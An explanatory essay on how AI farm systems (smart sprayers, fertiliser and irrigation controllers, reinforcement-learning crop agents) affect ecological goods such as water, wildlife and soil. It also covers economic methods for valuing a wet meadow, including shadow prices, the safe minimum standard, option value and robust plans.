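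A rival machine, ONE SMART SPRAY, produced similar results in maize and soybean trials in Kansas and Illinois. *Smart Sprayer Study Confirms AI’s Cost-Cutting Capabilities* (2026), from the Weed Science Society of America, reports that the machine cut herbicide costs without worsening weed control. The researchers still advise farmers to rotate crops and to spray residual herbicides, which stay active in the soil, across the whole field.

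Deere also sponsored trials in seven states, which found an average soybean gain of 131 kilograms per hectare over blanket spraying. None of these reports includes a measurement of wildlife or water quality. The Arkansas team, for example, concentrated on herbicide savings, grain yield, weeds that were missed and weeds that set seed.

### Driving, fertilising and felling

Automatic steering is already common. The US Department of Agriculture's *Precision Agriculture in the Digital Era* (2023) found it on more than half the area planted with major American field crops. Fully driverless work, like that of the Kentucky grower with 2,000 acres, is much less common. On Deere's X9 combine harvester, for example, an operator stays in the cab, although the company estimates that automation raises productivity by up to 20 per cent. These figures measure labour and machine time, which have no direct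 connection to the condition of the land.

Variable-rate equipment affects the land more directly, because it varies how much fertiliser or fungicide each spot receives. The new See & Spray estimates the living biomass below the boom and adjusts the dose as it moves. A Deere product manager told Doran that farmers can give more to denser crops, or give extra nutrients to plants that need to catch up.

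Either rule could be right for the harvest, but neither accounts for nitrate. If part of a field is thin because water stood on it all winter, extra nitrogen may do little for the wheat and wash into the stream, while a lower dose would save money and reduce the loss. If the same patch is thin because it lacks nitrogen, the extra dose could pay for itself and leave little nitrogen in the soil. Biomass alone does not distinguish the two cases, so the system also needs a soil map, a drainage map or a farmer's knowledge of where the field flooded.

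Forestry automated the decision of how to cut a trunk into logs decades ago. In Sweden and Finland, where machines do almost all commercial felling, a harvester grips a tree, cuts it and feeds the trunk through rollers that measure its length and diameter. A computer predicts the shape of the rest of the trunk and uses the sawmill's price list to choose the most valuable combination of logs. The calculation resembles Beckmann's tables, but the machine applies it to each tree in seconds.

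The price list assigns no value to a dead trunk left as habitat for beetles. Forest owners can still tell drivers to leave such trees, so the omission matters less while a person chooses what to fell than it would without a driver. *Exploring the feasibility of autonomous forestry operations* (2024), by Pedro La Hera and colleagues, describes an experimental unmanned machine that drives through a forest and loads cut logs by itself. It would need a much broader objective to choose which trees to fell.

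### Records, paperwork and advice

Farm software collects data on far more land than is treated by machines that make their own decisions. Deere & Co. reported 520 million "engaged acres" in its Operations Center, which stores records from connected machines. That is about a hundred times the area on which customers used See & Spray, one such decision-making system, in 2025. In September 2026 Deere added an AI assistant, JD. High Plains Journal's *Deere introduces JD, AI assistant that helps farmers put their data to work* (2026) describes it as turning years of field and machine records into practical advice while farmers stay in control.

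*The first job AI found on farm?* (Morrison, 2026) describes Catalyst Farming, a partnership of four large British farm businesses with 7,500 hectares between them. The partners use AI mainly to extract figures from different systems, standardise them and combine them. They see its present value in this work rather than in autonomous decisions, although they hope it will become a virtual adviser on operational, financial and environmental choices. Incompatible data systems are still a major obstacle. The partners also want better soil moisture forecasts to improve yield estimates and the use of inputs.

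AGMRI, a service from the American company Intelinair, analyses aerial images of maize and soybean fields during the season and alerts farmers to problems such as patchy emergence, weeds or a lack of nutrients. The farmer decides how to respond. These alerts can prevent waste, but they direct attention to threats to the crop. They would not reveal a decline in wild bees, because it would not discolour the maize.

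Helping farmers with paperwork may be one of the more useful ecological applications of AI agents. *How an AI agent helped a farmer beat the SFI deadline* (Case, 2026) reports that Clive Bailye, an arable farmer in Staffordshire, used an agent to complete an application to the Sustainable Farming Incentive, which pays English farmers for environmental work. Such payments matter because, in the English trial of flower margins and cover crops, the simpler system roughly broke even only with subsidies. An agent that makes them easier to claim could help habitat even if it doesn't measure wildlife.

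Agents that plan a whole season are still mostly at the research stage. Some simulations already include environmental costs. *Agri-SCHOLAR* (2026), for example, evaluates maize advice on yield, profit and sustainability, while the wheat trial by Kaushik and colleagues reported reward, yield and total inputs.

### Nine agents on a soybean farm

*Full-Season Agent Evaluation in Soybean Farm Operations under Real-World Agricultural Process Dynamics* (2026) comes closer to commercial conditions. It tests nine agent designs in an environment built from an operating research farm's process models, sensors, machinery procedures and historical records. The tests cover single operations, linked sequences of operations, and full seasons ending in a harvest.

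The full-season agents produced 34 per cent less soybean than the human-expert benchmark when they had no information from human experts, and 7 per cent less when they did. Guidance from a language model acting as the agricultural expert recovered some of the lost yield, but not as much as guidance from people.

As the planning period lengthened, the agents carried out fewer complete sequences correctly and yields fell. A good record on single operations is therefore weak evidence that an agent can manage slower effects, such as those on soil structure or groundwater.

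The abstract reports crop yield and whether the agent completed the full sequence correctly, but no ecological score. If an agent closed the remaining 7 per cent gap, it would match the experts' harvest, but its effect on the soil or nearby water would still be unknown. The large benefit from expert information suggests that a farmer could usefully tell an agent about things its sensors miss, such as which corner floods or where lapwings nest. However, the experiment tested whether such knowledge improves yield, not whether an agent would give up yield because of it.

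### How much protection a smaller dose buys

Makers often present lower input use as an environmental gain, and it often is. Other things being equal, less herbicide on a field leaves less to drift or wash off. But a reduction per hectare is only a proxy for the condition of a stream or a bird population, and for several reasons input use can fall without that condition improving.

The reported percentage saving in herbicide may cover only part of what the farmer applies. Suppose a soybean grower normally uses 2 kilograms of foliar herbicide and 1 kilogram of residual herbicide per hectare. Halving the foliar product is a 50 per cent saving by the usual measure, but it cuts the total by only a third. The products also differ in how toxic they are and how easily they reach water, so even the total weight is only a rough guide to harm.

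Where herbicide is sprayed also matters. Weeds often grow thickly at field edges, next to hedges and ditches, so a camera-guided sprayer could leave most of the middle untreated and still apply a full dose beside a stream. The average dose across the field would be low, but almost as much herbicide would reach the water as before.

Some wildlife depends on weeds. Finches and partridges eat weed seeds, and partridge chicks need insects that live on weeds. If a machine kills every weed with half the herbicide, the birds have no more food than they had under blanket spraying. They would benefit if the machine left some weeds alive, but its maker and most farmers regard that as a failure.

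Savings can also cause a rebound, as higher yields sometimes do. If a farmer halves herbicide use per hectare but sprays twice the area, total use stays the same. The spraying trials don't show whether this has happened, because they measured plots rather than farmers' later decisions about land. Irrigation has a longer record, and the expansion of farmed land is only part of the problem there.

### When saving water leaves less in the river

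Irrigation efficiency is the share of the water delivered to a farm that its crops use productively. Farmers can raise it by replacing flooded furrows with drip lines, or by letting a controller water only when the soil is dry. Commercial systems combine soil probes, weather forecasts and crop models for this purpose, and the language-model controller in *Mímir* does so in simulation.

Grafton, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *The paradox of irrigation efficiency*, argue that greater efficiency on farms rarely makes more water available to anyone else. Water that a farm appears to waste often drains back to a river or aquifer, where other people and wildlife use it. A simple balance shows the effect:

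W = T + N + R

Here W is the water a farm takes from the river, T is the amount its crops use, N evaporates without helping them, and R drains back. If Q is the flow above the farm, the flow below it is

Q − W + R = Q − T − N

The river therefore loses only the water that crops use or that evaporates. Suppose 200 units flow down to the farm each season, and all the drainage returns:

| Method | Taken from river | Used by crops | Evaporated without benefit | Returned | River below farm |
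|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded furrows | 100 | 55 | 10 | 35 | 135 |
| Drip, same amount taken | 100 | 85 | 5 | 10 | 110 |
| Drip, same crop water use | 64.7 | 55 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 141.8 |

In the second row, the farmer uses the extra efficiency to grow more. Efficiency rises from 55 to 85 per cent and the farm takes no more water, but the river below it loses 25 units. In the third row, the farmer grows the same crop and takes 35 fewer units of water. The river gains only about 7, because most of the apparent saving was water that used to flow back to the river.

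An agent scored on crop water use divided by water taken would get 85 per cent in both drip rows, even though one farm slightly helps the river and the other takes almost a fifth of its downstream flow. Limiting withdrawals to the old level of 100 would not prevent that loss either.

Farmers have good reasons to choose the second row. According to an article from Policy Forum, they usually respond to better equipment by giving existing crops more water, switching to crops that need more, and irrigating more land. Atlas of Science's *Confronting the paradox of irrigation efficiency*, a summary by three of the 2018 paper's researchers, gives examples. In Rajasthan, subsidised drip irrigation increased the water that farmers applied and consumed. Along the Snake River in Idaho, more efficient farms collectively reduced the water seeping into the aquifer. Subsidised drip systems had a similar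 effect on overused aquifers in Morocco.

Lisa Pfeiffer and Cynthia Lin (2014), in *Does efficient irrigation technology lead to reduced groundwater extraction?*, also found that farmers in Kansas pumped more after converting to more efficient sprinklers, partly because they changed crops. Dionisio Pérez-Blanco and colleagues (2021), in *Agricultural water saving through technologies*, called the expectation that efficient irrigation will save water a "zombie idea" that survives repeated contrary evidence.

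The paradox does not apply everywhere. If drainage runs into the sea or a salty aquifer, nobody downstream can use it, so reducing it does save water. Drainage also carries nitrate, so precise irrigation might improve the water in the village well below the hypothetical farm while reducing the amount that refills it. An agent would need to know where the drainage goes to judge which effect matters more.

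Grafton and colleagues recommend water accounts from the farm up to the river basin and a cap on extraction. They also recommend valuing the water left in streams, assessing the risks before efficiency rises, and better understanding what irrigators gain. An irrigation agent could supply detailed records for these accounts, but it could not set the cap for a river its farm shares with hundreds of others.

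### Small fields and mixed crops

The same machines could make more varied farming practical. Large equipment is best suited to large, uniform fields because a driver's time is expensive and every turn wastes some of it, which is partly why farmers have removed hedges and ploughed up corners. A smaller, driverless machine can work slowly around a pond or a patch of flowers without adding much to the wage bill.

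*Economics of field size and shape for autonomous crop machines* (Al-Amin, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues, 2023) used data from a British demonstration farm to model grain production. Small autonomous machines could farm 1-hectare fields at a profit, while larger equipment with human drivers could not. On small, irregular fields, the autonomous machines reduced the cost of wheat by €24 to €46 a tonne. The model covers costs and working time but not wildlife, so the benefit to wildlife is an inference from keeping small fields and their edges.

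Researchers at ZALF, a German centre for agricultural landscape research, are testing a finer pattern on real land. Their patchCROP experiment in Brandenburg places 30 plots of about half a hectare inside a 70-hectare field and matches crop rotations to differences in the soil. Such layouts are awkward to farm with ordinary machinery because neighbouring plots need sowing, spraying and harvesting at different times. They may also raise yields, since Tamburini and colleagues found that yields usually rose when farmers added crop species.

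*Farm robots* (Daum, 2021) describes two possible outcomes. In one, small robots tend a varied landscape with few chemicals. In the other, large machines work monocultures on land that owners have cleared and reshaped to suit the machines. The second is closer to how foresters once rearranged woodland to suit their volume tables.

Better weed detectors make lower herbicide doses possible, but they can also make it cheaper to keep a uniform crop free of weeds. To leave some weeds for birds, a machine would need a camera that can tell weed species apart, not only crop from weed. A wheat grower might tolerate field pansies, which compete weakly with the crop, but the Arkansas trial shows that tolerating Palmer amaranth quickly becomes expensive. The farmer would also need a reason to spare the pansies, since leaving them would do little to increase the harvest or reduce the herbicide bill.

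## Ways of weighing a good that has no trusted price

A farmer who leaves some weeds for the birds or keeps a meadow wet gives up income, which an agent can estimate, for benefits that it usually can't. Some economists and philosophers would put a price on these benefits, and others would refuse to. To compare their proposals, suppose that draining a 5-hectare wet meadow would earn the farmer $2,000 a year after all costs.

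An agent that compares plans by profit alone gives the ecological goods a weight of zero, because no change in them can alter its choice. If an owner leaves the meadow out of the comparison because nobody knows its value, the agent treats that value as zero, which is less plausible than most other values.

The estimate of the meadow's value doesn't have to be exact. Draining is a mistake if the meadow is worth more than $2,000 a year, which is $5 per household if 400 households drink from the village well. Whether it is worth $3,000 or $30,000 makes no difference to this decision.

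### Shadow prices

A shadow price is a money value assigned to a good that has no market. One way to estimate it is by replacement cost, the cost of providing the same service by other means. Development Asia's *How to Assign Value to Ecosystem Services* gives the example of valuing a wetland that purifies water at the cost of building and running a water treatment plant.

Suppose the village would otherwise need a water treatment plant that costs $40,000 to build and $1,000 a year to run. At 10 per cent interest, construction costs $4,000 a year, which brings the total to $5,000 a year and makes the meadow look well worth keeping. But this estimate is far too high if the meadow removes little nitrate, or if the village could buy clean water from a neighbour for $1,500 a year. The estimate also leaves out the orchid, which no treatment plant can replace.

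People's behaviour reveals little about the value of an orchid, so researchers ask them directly in stated-preference surveys. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) examines one common format, in which each household answers a single yes-or-no question, much like a vote, such as whether it would support protecting the meadow at a cost of $10 a year. Different households see different prices, and researchers estimate an average value from how quickly support falls as the price rises. In a choice experiment, people instead choose among several plans that differ in cost, water quality and number of flowers.

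Suppose the survey gives an average of $12 per household, or $4,800 for the village. People may promise more than they would pay. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2003) compared promised with actual payments in 28 studies and found a median ratio of only about 1.35, though economists widely believe people overstate values by a factor of two or three. Dividing the village's figure by 1.35 leaves about $3,560 and dividing it by two leaves $2,400, so in either case the farmer should keep the meadow, but dividing it by three leaves $1,600, and then the farmer should drain it.

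Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, calls the method hopeless. Besides overstatement, Hausman objects that people offer much the same amount for a small benefit as for a large one (the scope problem). Answers also depend heavily on whether researchers ask what people would pay to keep something or what they would accept to lose it. The OECD notes that Hausman thinks "no number is still better than a contingent valuation number" and would rather have experts set the values.

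Supporters of surveys have responded by tightening the methods. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) recommends practices for valuing both goods that people use and goods they value without using. Hausman's preference for no number also makes more sense for a legislature, which can debate the meadow without one, than for an agent that would treat a missing number as zero.

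Whether to ask people what they would pay to keep a good or what they would accept to lose it depends on who has a right to the good, so better questionnaires cannot settle the choice. Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, explains that if the right belongs to the people who benefit from conservation, the correct measure is the compensation they would need for the loss. This is generally more than they would pay to prevent it. Villagers might pay $12 a year to protect their well but demand $60 to let a farmer pollute it. An agent's developer who chooses the $12 figure has assumed that the villagers must pay the farmer for clean water.

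Few developers would commission a survey for every meadow, and many would probably look up an average. *Economic values for ecosystem services* (Brander, de Groot and colleagues, 2024) summarises a database of more than 9,400 estimates from over 1,300 studies. In dollars adjusted for purchasing power, the average yearly value per hectare is about $34,000 for inland wetlands, $5,900 for natural grassland and $17,400 for intensively used land, which includes cropland. A wet meadow could reasonably count as wetland or as grassland. Turning it into a wheat field appears to lose nearly $17,000 per hectare a year if the developer calls it wetland, but to gain more than $11,000 if the developer calls it grassland.

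The components of the wetland average also fit the meadow poorly. Recreation makes up over a third of the average, but this meadow may not have a footpath. The value people place on a wetland's existence averages only $63 per hectare, based on nine estimates. Brander and colleagues stress that values vary greatly within each type of land, and that anyone who uses them elsewhere must adjust for local conditions.

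Counting every service does not guarantee that conservation wins either. *Putting a Price on Ecosystem Services* (Issues in Science and Technology), written after more than two decades of work on the subject, casts doubt on the common claim that it does. If several other wetlands filter the same stream, for instance, losing one may barely change the water quality.

A shadow price is most convincing for the well, where engineers can measure nitrate and estimate the cost of removing it. For the orchid, the choice of survey question and correction can determine the price, so an agent should show the range of estimates and the price at which its recommendation would change.

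### Keeping a safe minimum

The economist Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the safe minimum standard, a rule that doesn't require a price for the good. Under this rule, society keeps enough of a species or natural resource to avoid an irreversible loss, unless the cost is unacceptably large. In *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, Bishop and Scott describe the rule's supporters as critics who think mainstream economics is not cautious enough about the long run.

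The rule reverses the usual burden of proof. The farmer has to estimate only the cost of keeping the meadow, which is much easier than estimating its benefits. Bishop argues that nobody can foresee which species will turn out to matter. People long treated the horseshoe crab as a pest, and some American states paid bounties for it, before medical researchers found it useful for detecting bacterial toxins.

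Bishop applied the standard to the California condor, of which about 50 remained. Protecting it would cost at most around $3 million a year, mainly because companies could not drill for oil near the nests. Bishop remarked that this was perhaps one per cent of what Americans spent on chewing gum.

Ciriacy-Wantrup used game theory to justify the standard as a way to minimize the worst possible loss. Bishop points out that, taken literally, this would mean spending $299,999,999 to prevent a possible loss of $300 million, however unlikely. The practical version works more like house insurance, which most people buy if it is cheap and go without if it costs too much. Ciriacy-Wantrup expected the cost to be low in most cases if people acted before a species was nearly gone.

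Even the basic appeal to game theory fails, according to Ready and Bishop, in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*. They show that two equally plausible versions of the game give opposite answers. The meadow can illustrate how this happens:

- **The meadow certainly filters nitrate, but nitrate may never become a problem.** Keeping the meadow costs $2,000 a year. Draining it could cost the village $5,000. Keeping it has the smaller worst loss.
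- **Nitrate is certainly a problem, but the meadow may not filter it.** If the farmer keeps the meadow and it filters nothing, the losses are $2,000 on the farm and $5,000 in the village. If the farmer drains it, the loss is $5,000. Draining now has the smaller worst loss.

The case for the standard therefore has to be moral. Bishop describes its aim as sparing future generations uncertain but possibly large losses when the present generation can do so without excessive sacrifice. In *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, Bishop (1978) adds that how much sacrifice is excessive is a question of fairness between generations.

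Economists cannot answer that question. Bishop calls it a social decision, to which they can contribute only by putting the figures in perspective. If the farm's yearly profit is $80,000, an agent could similarly report that $2,000 is 2.5 per cent of it, but not whether that is acceptable. The farmer has a reason to want a very low limit on the cost and the villagers a very high one, so a limit that a public body sets in advance would be fairer than one that either side sets during a dispute.

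Small costs also add up, an objection Bishop acknowledges. If the farmer forgoes $2,000 on each of 20 occasions, half the farm's profit is gone. An agent applying the standard should therefore keep a running total of these costs.

On these figures, the standard favours keeping the meadow if draining it would push something below its safe minimum. Drainage would clearly do that if this is the orchid's last site in the region. If the orchid also grows in 20 nearby meadows, losing this one would not endanger it, and the standard would allow drainage unless it threatened the well.

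### Waiting to learn

Sometimes the farmer can find out what the meadow does before deciding. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this chance to learn strengthens the case for delay when an action is irreversible. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The extra value of waiting is called option value, or quasi-option value, and the OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as its three conditions.

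Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the meadow provides nothing of value and a 30 per cent chance that it provides $5,000 of value a year. A one-year survey would establish which is true. The discount rate is 10 per cent, so a yearly payment that starts next year and continues for ever has a present value of ten times the yearly amount.

On average the meadow provides 0.3 × $5,000 = $1,500 a year, so draining it gains $500 a year. The gain from draining now, compared with keeping the meadow for good, is

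500 + 500/0.1 = 500 + 5,000 = $5,500

If the farmer waits for the survey, nothing changes in the first year. If the survey then finds that the meadow provides nothing, the farmer drains it and gains $2,000 a year from the second year on, which is worth $20,000 today. If the meadow turns out to be valuable, the farmer keeps it and gains nothing from drainage. Waiting is therefore worth

0.7 × 20,000 + 0.3 × 0 = $14,000

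The difference is $8,500, so the survey is worth doing if it costs less than that. An agent that used only the average would have drained the meadow, even though there was nearly a one-in-three chance of losing $3,000 every year afterwards.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. In slightly simplified notation,

option value = E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D])

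where K is the later benefit of keeping the land as it is, D is the later benefit of developing it, and E[ ] means the average over everything that might be true. The first term is the average result if the owner learns the truth and then picks the better action. The second is the result if the owner must pick by the averages. Choosing after learning can never do worse on average, so the option value is never negative, even for an owner who doesn't mind risk. For the meadow it is 14,000 − 5,000 = $9,000. Subtracting the $500 that the farmer expects to lose by waiting a year gives the same $8,500.

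Real surveys make mistakes. If this one were right 80 per cent of the time in either case, waiting for it would be worth $9,400 and the most the farmer should pay for it would fall to $3,900. If it were right less than about 63 per cent of the time, it would not justify the delay even if it were free. Waiting ten years for a perfect survey would be worth about $5,900, barely more than draining at once, and if the survey took eleven years, the farmer would do better to drain now. This loss of value over time is a serious weakness if nitrate takes a decade to reach the well.

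The calculation also assumes that the farmer can learn without draining. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Hanemann and Fisher (1985) explain that Arrow and Fisher had in mind information that arrives whether or not development goes ahead. If the farmer can learn how drainage affects the stream only by draining some land, the case for leaving everything untouched is weaker. The farmer might then drain a small corner and monitor the water. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) finds that some of the theory's conclusions also need changing when owners can develop part of a site.

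Learning does not always favour conservation. If the meadow had a 50 per cent chance of being valuable, keeping it would be worth $500 a year more on average than draining it, but there would be a 50 per cent chance that a survey would lead the farmer to drain it.

If no survey can ever settle the value, this reason for waiting disappears. The farmer would face the same averages next year as today, so draining then would be worth $5,000 instead of $5,500. Fisher also says that postponement gains nothing without learning. Sampling can show how much nitrate the meadow removes, but counting orchids will not establish how much they matter. An agent that keeps postponing drainage for the orchid's sake, without expecting to learn anything, has in practice decided to keep the meadow and needs the safe minimum standard or some other reason to justify that.

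### Choosing a plan that works across many weights

People who can't agree on a single value may still agree on a range. The agent can then calculate how each plan would perform across that range and look for one that is never very bad. Suppose the farmer could also drain only the driest 2 hectares, which would earn $900 a year and destroy a fifth of the meadow's value. The yearly results, compared with keeping the whole meadow, would be:

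| Plan | Meadow worth $0 | Worth $1,000 | Worth $3,000 | Worth $5,000 | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain all 5 hectares | $2,000 | $1,000 | −$1,000 | −$3,000 | $3,000 |
| Drain 2 hectares | $900 | $700 | $300 | −$100 | $1,100 |
| Keep it all | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2,000 |

The shortfall is how far a plan falls below the best plan for that value. If the farmer and the villagers will accept a shortfall of up to $1,500, only partial drainage qualifies. It is also the best of the three plans for any value between $1,375 and $4,500, so people who disagree within those limits don't need to settle their disagreement.

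The same approach works with several goods. *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics* (Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill, 1998) describes an impact matrix, a table with a column for each plan and a row for each criterion. Entries can be figures or verbal judgements. Usually no plan is best in every row, so people must look for a compromise.

The result depends on which values people are willing to consider. If someone persuades the group that the meadow might be worth more than $14,500 a year, keeping all of it has the smallest maximum shortfall. An extreme value can determine the decision even if it is very unlikely, much as in Bishop's example of the $300 million loss. A developer who wanted more drainage could cap the range at $1,000.

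The compromise might also fail, because draining 2 hectares could lower the water table under the other 3. The farmer would then get less than half the income and still lose most of the orchids. Before proposing a compromise, an agent should check that protecting part of the good would actually preserve that part. Publishing the range and the points at which the preferred plan changes would let others challenge both assumptions.

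### Refusing a common scale

Anyone who uses shadow prices or weights assumes that clean water, bees and orchids belong on one scale. Martinez-Alier and colleagues reject this assumption. They call values incommensurable when no common unit can measure them all, but they don't think this rules out a rational choice between them.

In 1919, the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared two factories with the same output. One used 200 workers and 100 tons of coal, and the other used 300 workers and 40 tons. Market prices would show which was cheaper to run, but Neurath thought the better choice also depended on whether later generations would need the coal and how well people might learn to use water and solar power. He saw no way to reduce these considerations to one unit. Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek replied that rational economic calculation was impossible without prices.

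Martinez-Alier and colleagues add an argument from language. What counts as "good" depends on the kind of thing someone is judging, so a good economist is not necessarily a good person. In the same way, a field can be a good place for wheat and a bad place for orchids. Whether the field would be better if it were drained therefore depends on what someone is judging it as.

Sometimes people refuse to trade a good at all. The U'wa people of Colombia declared their land sacred to keep oil companies from exploring it, and for them no payment could offset its loss. According to Pascual and colleagues, a planner can compare hectares of habitat lost with hectares restored, and can overlay maps of different benefits, but jobs from a development and the loss of a sacred site may have no common measure. Decision-makers then have to consider them side by side, in discussion with the people affected.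 EnvJustice's *Value incommensurability* (2012) notes that groups with little power often use several standards of value to defend their livelihoods and surroundings.

For the meadow, the agent would list the farmer's $2,000, the expected nitrate in the well, the 140 flowering orchids and the family's four generations of mowing, without adding them up. The farmer, the family and the villagers would then discuss the list. They could agree on what Martinez-Alier and colleagues call a veto threshold, such as the legal limit for nitrate, and reject any plan that would exceed it, regardless of profit.

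Economists often object that every choice implies a price, which is true in a limited sense. If the group keeps the meadow, the meadow is worth at least $2,000 a year to its members. That does not mean they would drain it for $2,001, because a family that would refuse any offer makes the same choice as one that would sell for $3,000. The figure also does not necessarily apply to another meadow.

A more practical worry is that a group that never compares costs may waste money. It might spend $2,000 a year protecting 140 orchids when the same money could protect 1,000 in the next valley. But that comparison needs no common scale, because both options are measured in orchids. Martinez-Alier and colleagues oppose economic valuation only when a decision considers nothing else.

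Discussion takes time, and Pascual and colleagues warn that unequal power can determine whose views count. A farmer who employs half the village, for example, might hear few objections. Discussion may also end without a decision, so the group needs to agree in advance what happens in that case. If the agent drained the meadow whenever a meeting ended without agreement, it would again be giving the other goods no weight.

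### Reversible choices and poor households

Most decisions on a farm don't deserve a survey or a meeting. Suppose the agent considers mowing the meadow two weeks early for one year. The orchids might set less seed, but established plants would probably flower again the next summer, so an error would be small and the farmer could correct it. Draining the meadow is a very different case:

| Method | Mowing early for one year | Draining the meadow | Main risk for poor people |
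|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow price | Use a rough figure and revise it | A wrong price could cause a permanent loss | They can pay less, so their wishes count for less |
| Safe minimum standard | Seldom applies | Keep it if the cost is tolerable | The farmer may bear the whole cost |
| Waiting to learn | Mow and watch what happens | Survey first if the result could change the decision | Delay costs income |
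| Acceptable across weights | Many plans will do | Consider draining part | Others may choose the range |
| No common scale | Seldom worth a meeting | Discuss it before acting | Influential people may dominate |

The case for waiting depends most on how reversible the action is. In the survey example, suppose the farmer could drain the meadow now, still learn its value within a year, and fully restore it if necessary. Draining first would then beat waiting as long as restoration cost less than about $1,800. Restoring a drained meadow would normally cost far more, if it were possible at all, so the farmer should wait. Recovering from early mowing costs almost nothing, so the agent can try it.

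An agent could use rough prices for routine, reversible work. Before an irreversible action, it should look for information that could change the decision. If none is available, the safe minimum standard is the better default, because the cost of keeping the good is usually easier to estimate than its value. The agent can then try a range of weights to see whether a partial plan is worth discussing.

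A $2,000 loss is much more serious for a farmer who earns $10,000 than for one who earns $80,000. Pascual and colleagues note that analysts can weight values to allow for differences in income. One method makes the weight inversely proportional to income. If the average villager earns $30,000, a dollar counts three times as much for the poorer farmer, so the $2,000 loss counts as $6,000. That is more than the $5,000 cost to the village, so the calculation would favour drainage. If the villagers were poorer than the farmer, the same method would strengthen the case for keeping the meadow.

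The village can avoid this conflict by paying the farmer. If it pays $2,500 a year, or $6.25 per household, the farmer earns more than from wheat and the village spends half of what a treatment plant would cost. A conservation rule that makes a poor farmer bear the loss may also fail. According to Pascual and colleagues, protected areas that undermine local livelihoods often cause conflict, which can make the protection less effective.

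Food buyers would hardly notice losing the wheat from one meadow, but a rule that many farms follow could affect them more. If the rule cut the world's wheat harvest by 1 per cent, the price would rise by about 2 per cent under the simple market model used earlier for displaced production. A household that spends a fifth of its income on wheat would then lose up to 0.4 per cent of its income. Such households may live on another continent, beyond the reach of any village survey, so anyone who sets a rule for thousands of farms has to count them separately.

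## Putting ecological goods into the reward and the constraints

After a developer sets a price for clean water or a limit on pollution, the agent still has to learn to act on it. Crop researchers have experimented with both prices and limits since 2021, mainly for nitrogen, because crop simulators already estimate how much of it a field loses.

### Learning from simulated seasons

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives scores and gradually favours the actions that score well. Learning on real land would ruin many harvests, so the agent practises in a simulator that calculates each day's growth from weather, soil and management. DSSAT, which agronomists have used for more than 30 years, is one of the most common simulators. In 2022 Romain Gautron and colleagues released gym-DSSAT, which lets a learning agent read the simulated field every day and decide what to apply.

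A typical reward is

score = pY − cN − wL

where Y is the harvest, N the nitrogen applied and L the nitrate leached, all in kilograms per hectare. The market supplies the crop price p and the fertiliser price c, but the developer has to choose w, the penalty for each kilogram leached.

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2022) trained maize agents on a reward of this kind in *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations*. At first, an agent chose nitrogen doses at random. After each simulated day, a neural network updated its estimate of the total score each dose would lead to, using that day's penalties and its own estimate for the days to come. Over 1,200 seasons, the agent increasingly picked the dose with the highest estimate instead of a random one.

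Fertiliser lowers the agent's score on the day it is applied, but the harvest raises the score only months later, so an agent can learn that doing nothing is safest. *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports that every agent given only the readings a farmer could obtain learned to apply no fertiliser and no water. The researchers then trained one agent on all the simulator's data, including daily leaching, and trained a second to imitate its decisions using only the farmer's readings. In a simulated Florida season, the second agent earned $1,408 per hectare and the first earned $1,425. A leaching penalty can therefore influence the decisions of an agent that will never have a leaching sensor, provided the simulator models leaching accurately.

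### What a heavier penalty changes

The earliest of these rewards, in *CropGym* (Overweg, Berghuijs and Athanasiadis, 2021), had no leaching term, so it penalised nitrogen equally whether the crop took it up or rain washed it away. The agent could fertilise simulated Dutch winter wheat once a week. Its reward was the extra yield over an unfertilised crop, minus a weight times the fertiliser applied. A weight of about 1 matched market prices, but the researchers used 10 to discourage pollution. The trained agent outscored standard practice in three of four test years.

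Wu and colleagues' leaching term distinguishes between schedules that apply the same amount of nitrogen but leach different amounts. In their unirrigated Florida season, the trained agent and a standard schedule both applied 80 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. Because the agent timed its applications better, its field leached 33 kilograms, compared with 65 under the standard schedule, and its maize plants weighed 35 per cent more.

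Tao and colleagues varied the reward itself. Their Florida results, per hectare, were:

| Reward used in training | Nitrogen applied (kg) | Nitrate leached (kg) | Yield (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: growers' guideline | 360 | 213 | 10,772 |
| Profit | 200 | 36 | 10,852 |
| Profit, nitrogen price doubled | 160 | 35 | 10,358 |
| Profit, nitrogen free | 19,920 | 6,205 | 10,865 |
| With leaching penalty | 200 | 39 | 10,926 |

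The agent with free nitrogen applied almost 20 tonnes per hectare because its reward included no penalty for applying more. At realistic prices, though, the cost of fertiliser and water accounted for nearly all the reduction in leaching. The agent trained with a leaching penalty leached slightly more than the one trained on profit, and it also scored slightly lower on the reward that included the penalty, 1,651 against 1,673. Tao and colleagues evaluated only one trained agent for each reward, so a difference this small probably reflects luck in training.

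Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested this more systematically in *Learning-based agricultural management in partially observable environments subject to climate variability*. For maize in Iowa, they raised w from zero to 50 times the price of nitrogen. The agent applied the same total dose but moved applications away from rainy days, and leaching fell.

That agent had very little incentive to reduce leaching, however, because its simulated field leached only 0.12 kilograms per hectare. At five times the nitrogen price, the whole season's penalty was about 23 cents in a score of 584. The simulation also ran only from April to October, so the penalty could not discourage leaching in winter and early spring.

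Later work has added crops and better learning methods more often than ecological terms. *WOFOSTGym* (2025) covers both annual and perennial crops. *NDRL* (2025) trains a cotton agent with penalties for water and nitrogen stress, which measure harm to the crop, not to the environment. *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection* keeps a leaching penalty in its reward but does not include leaching among its measures of success.

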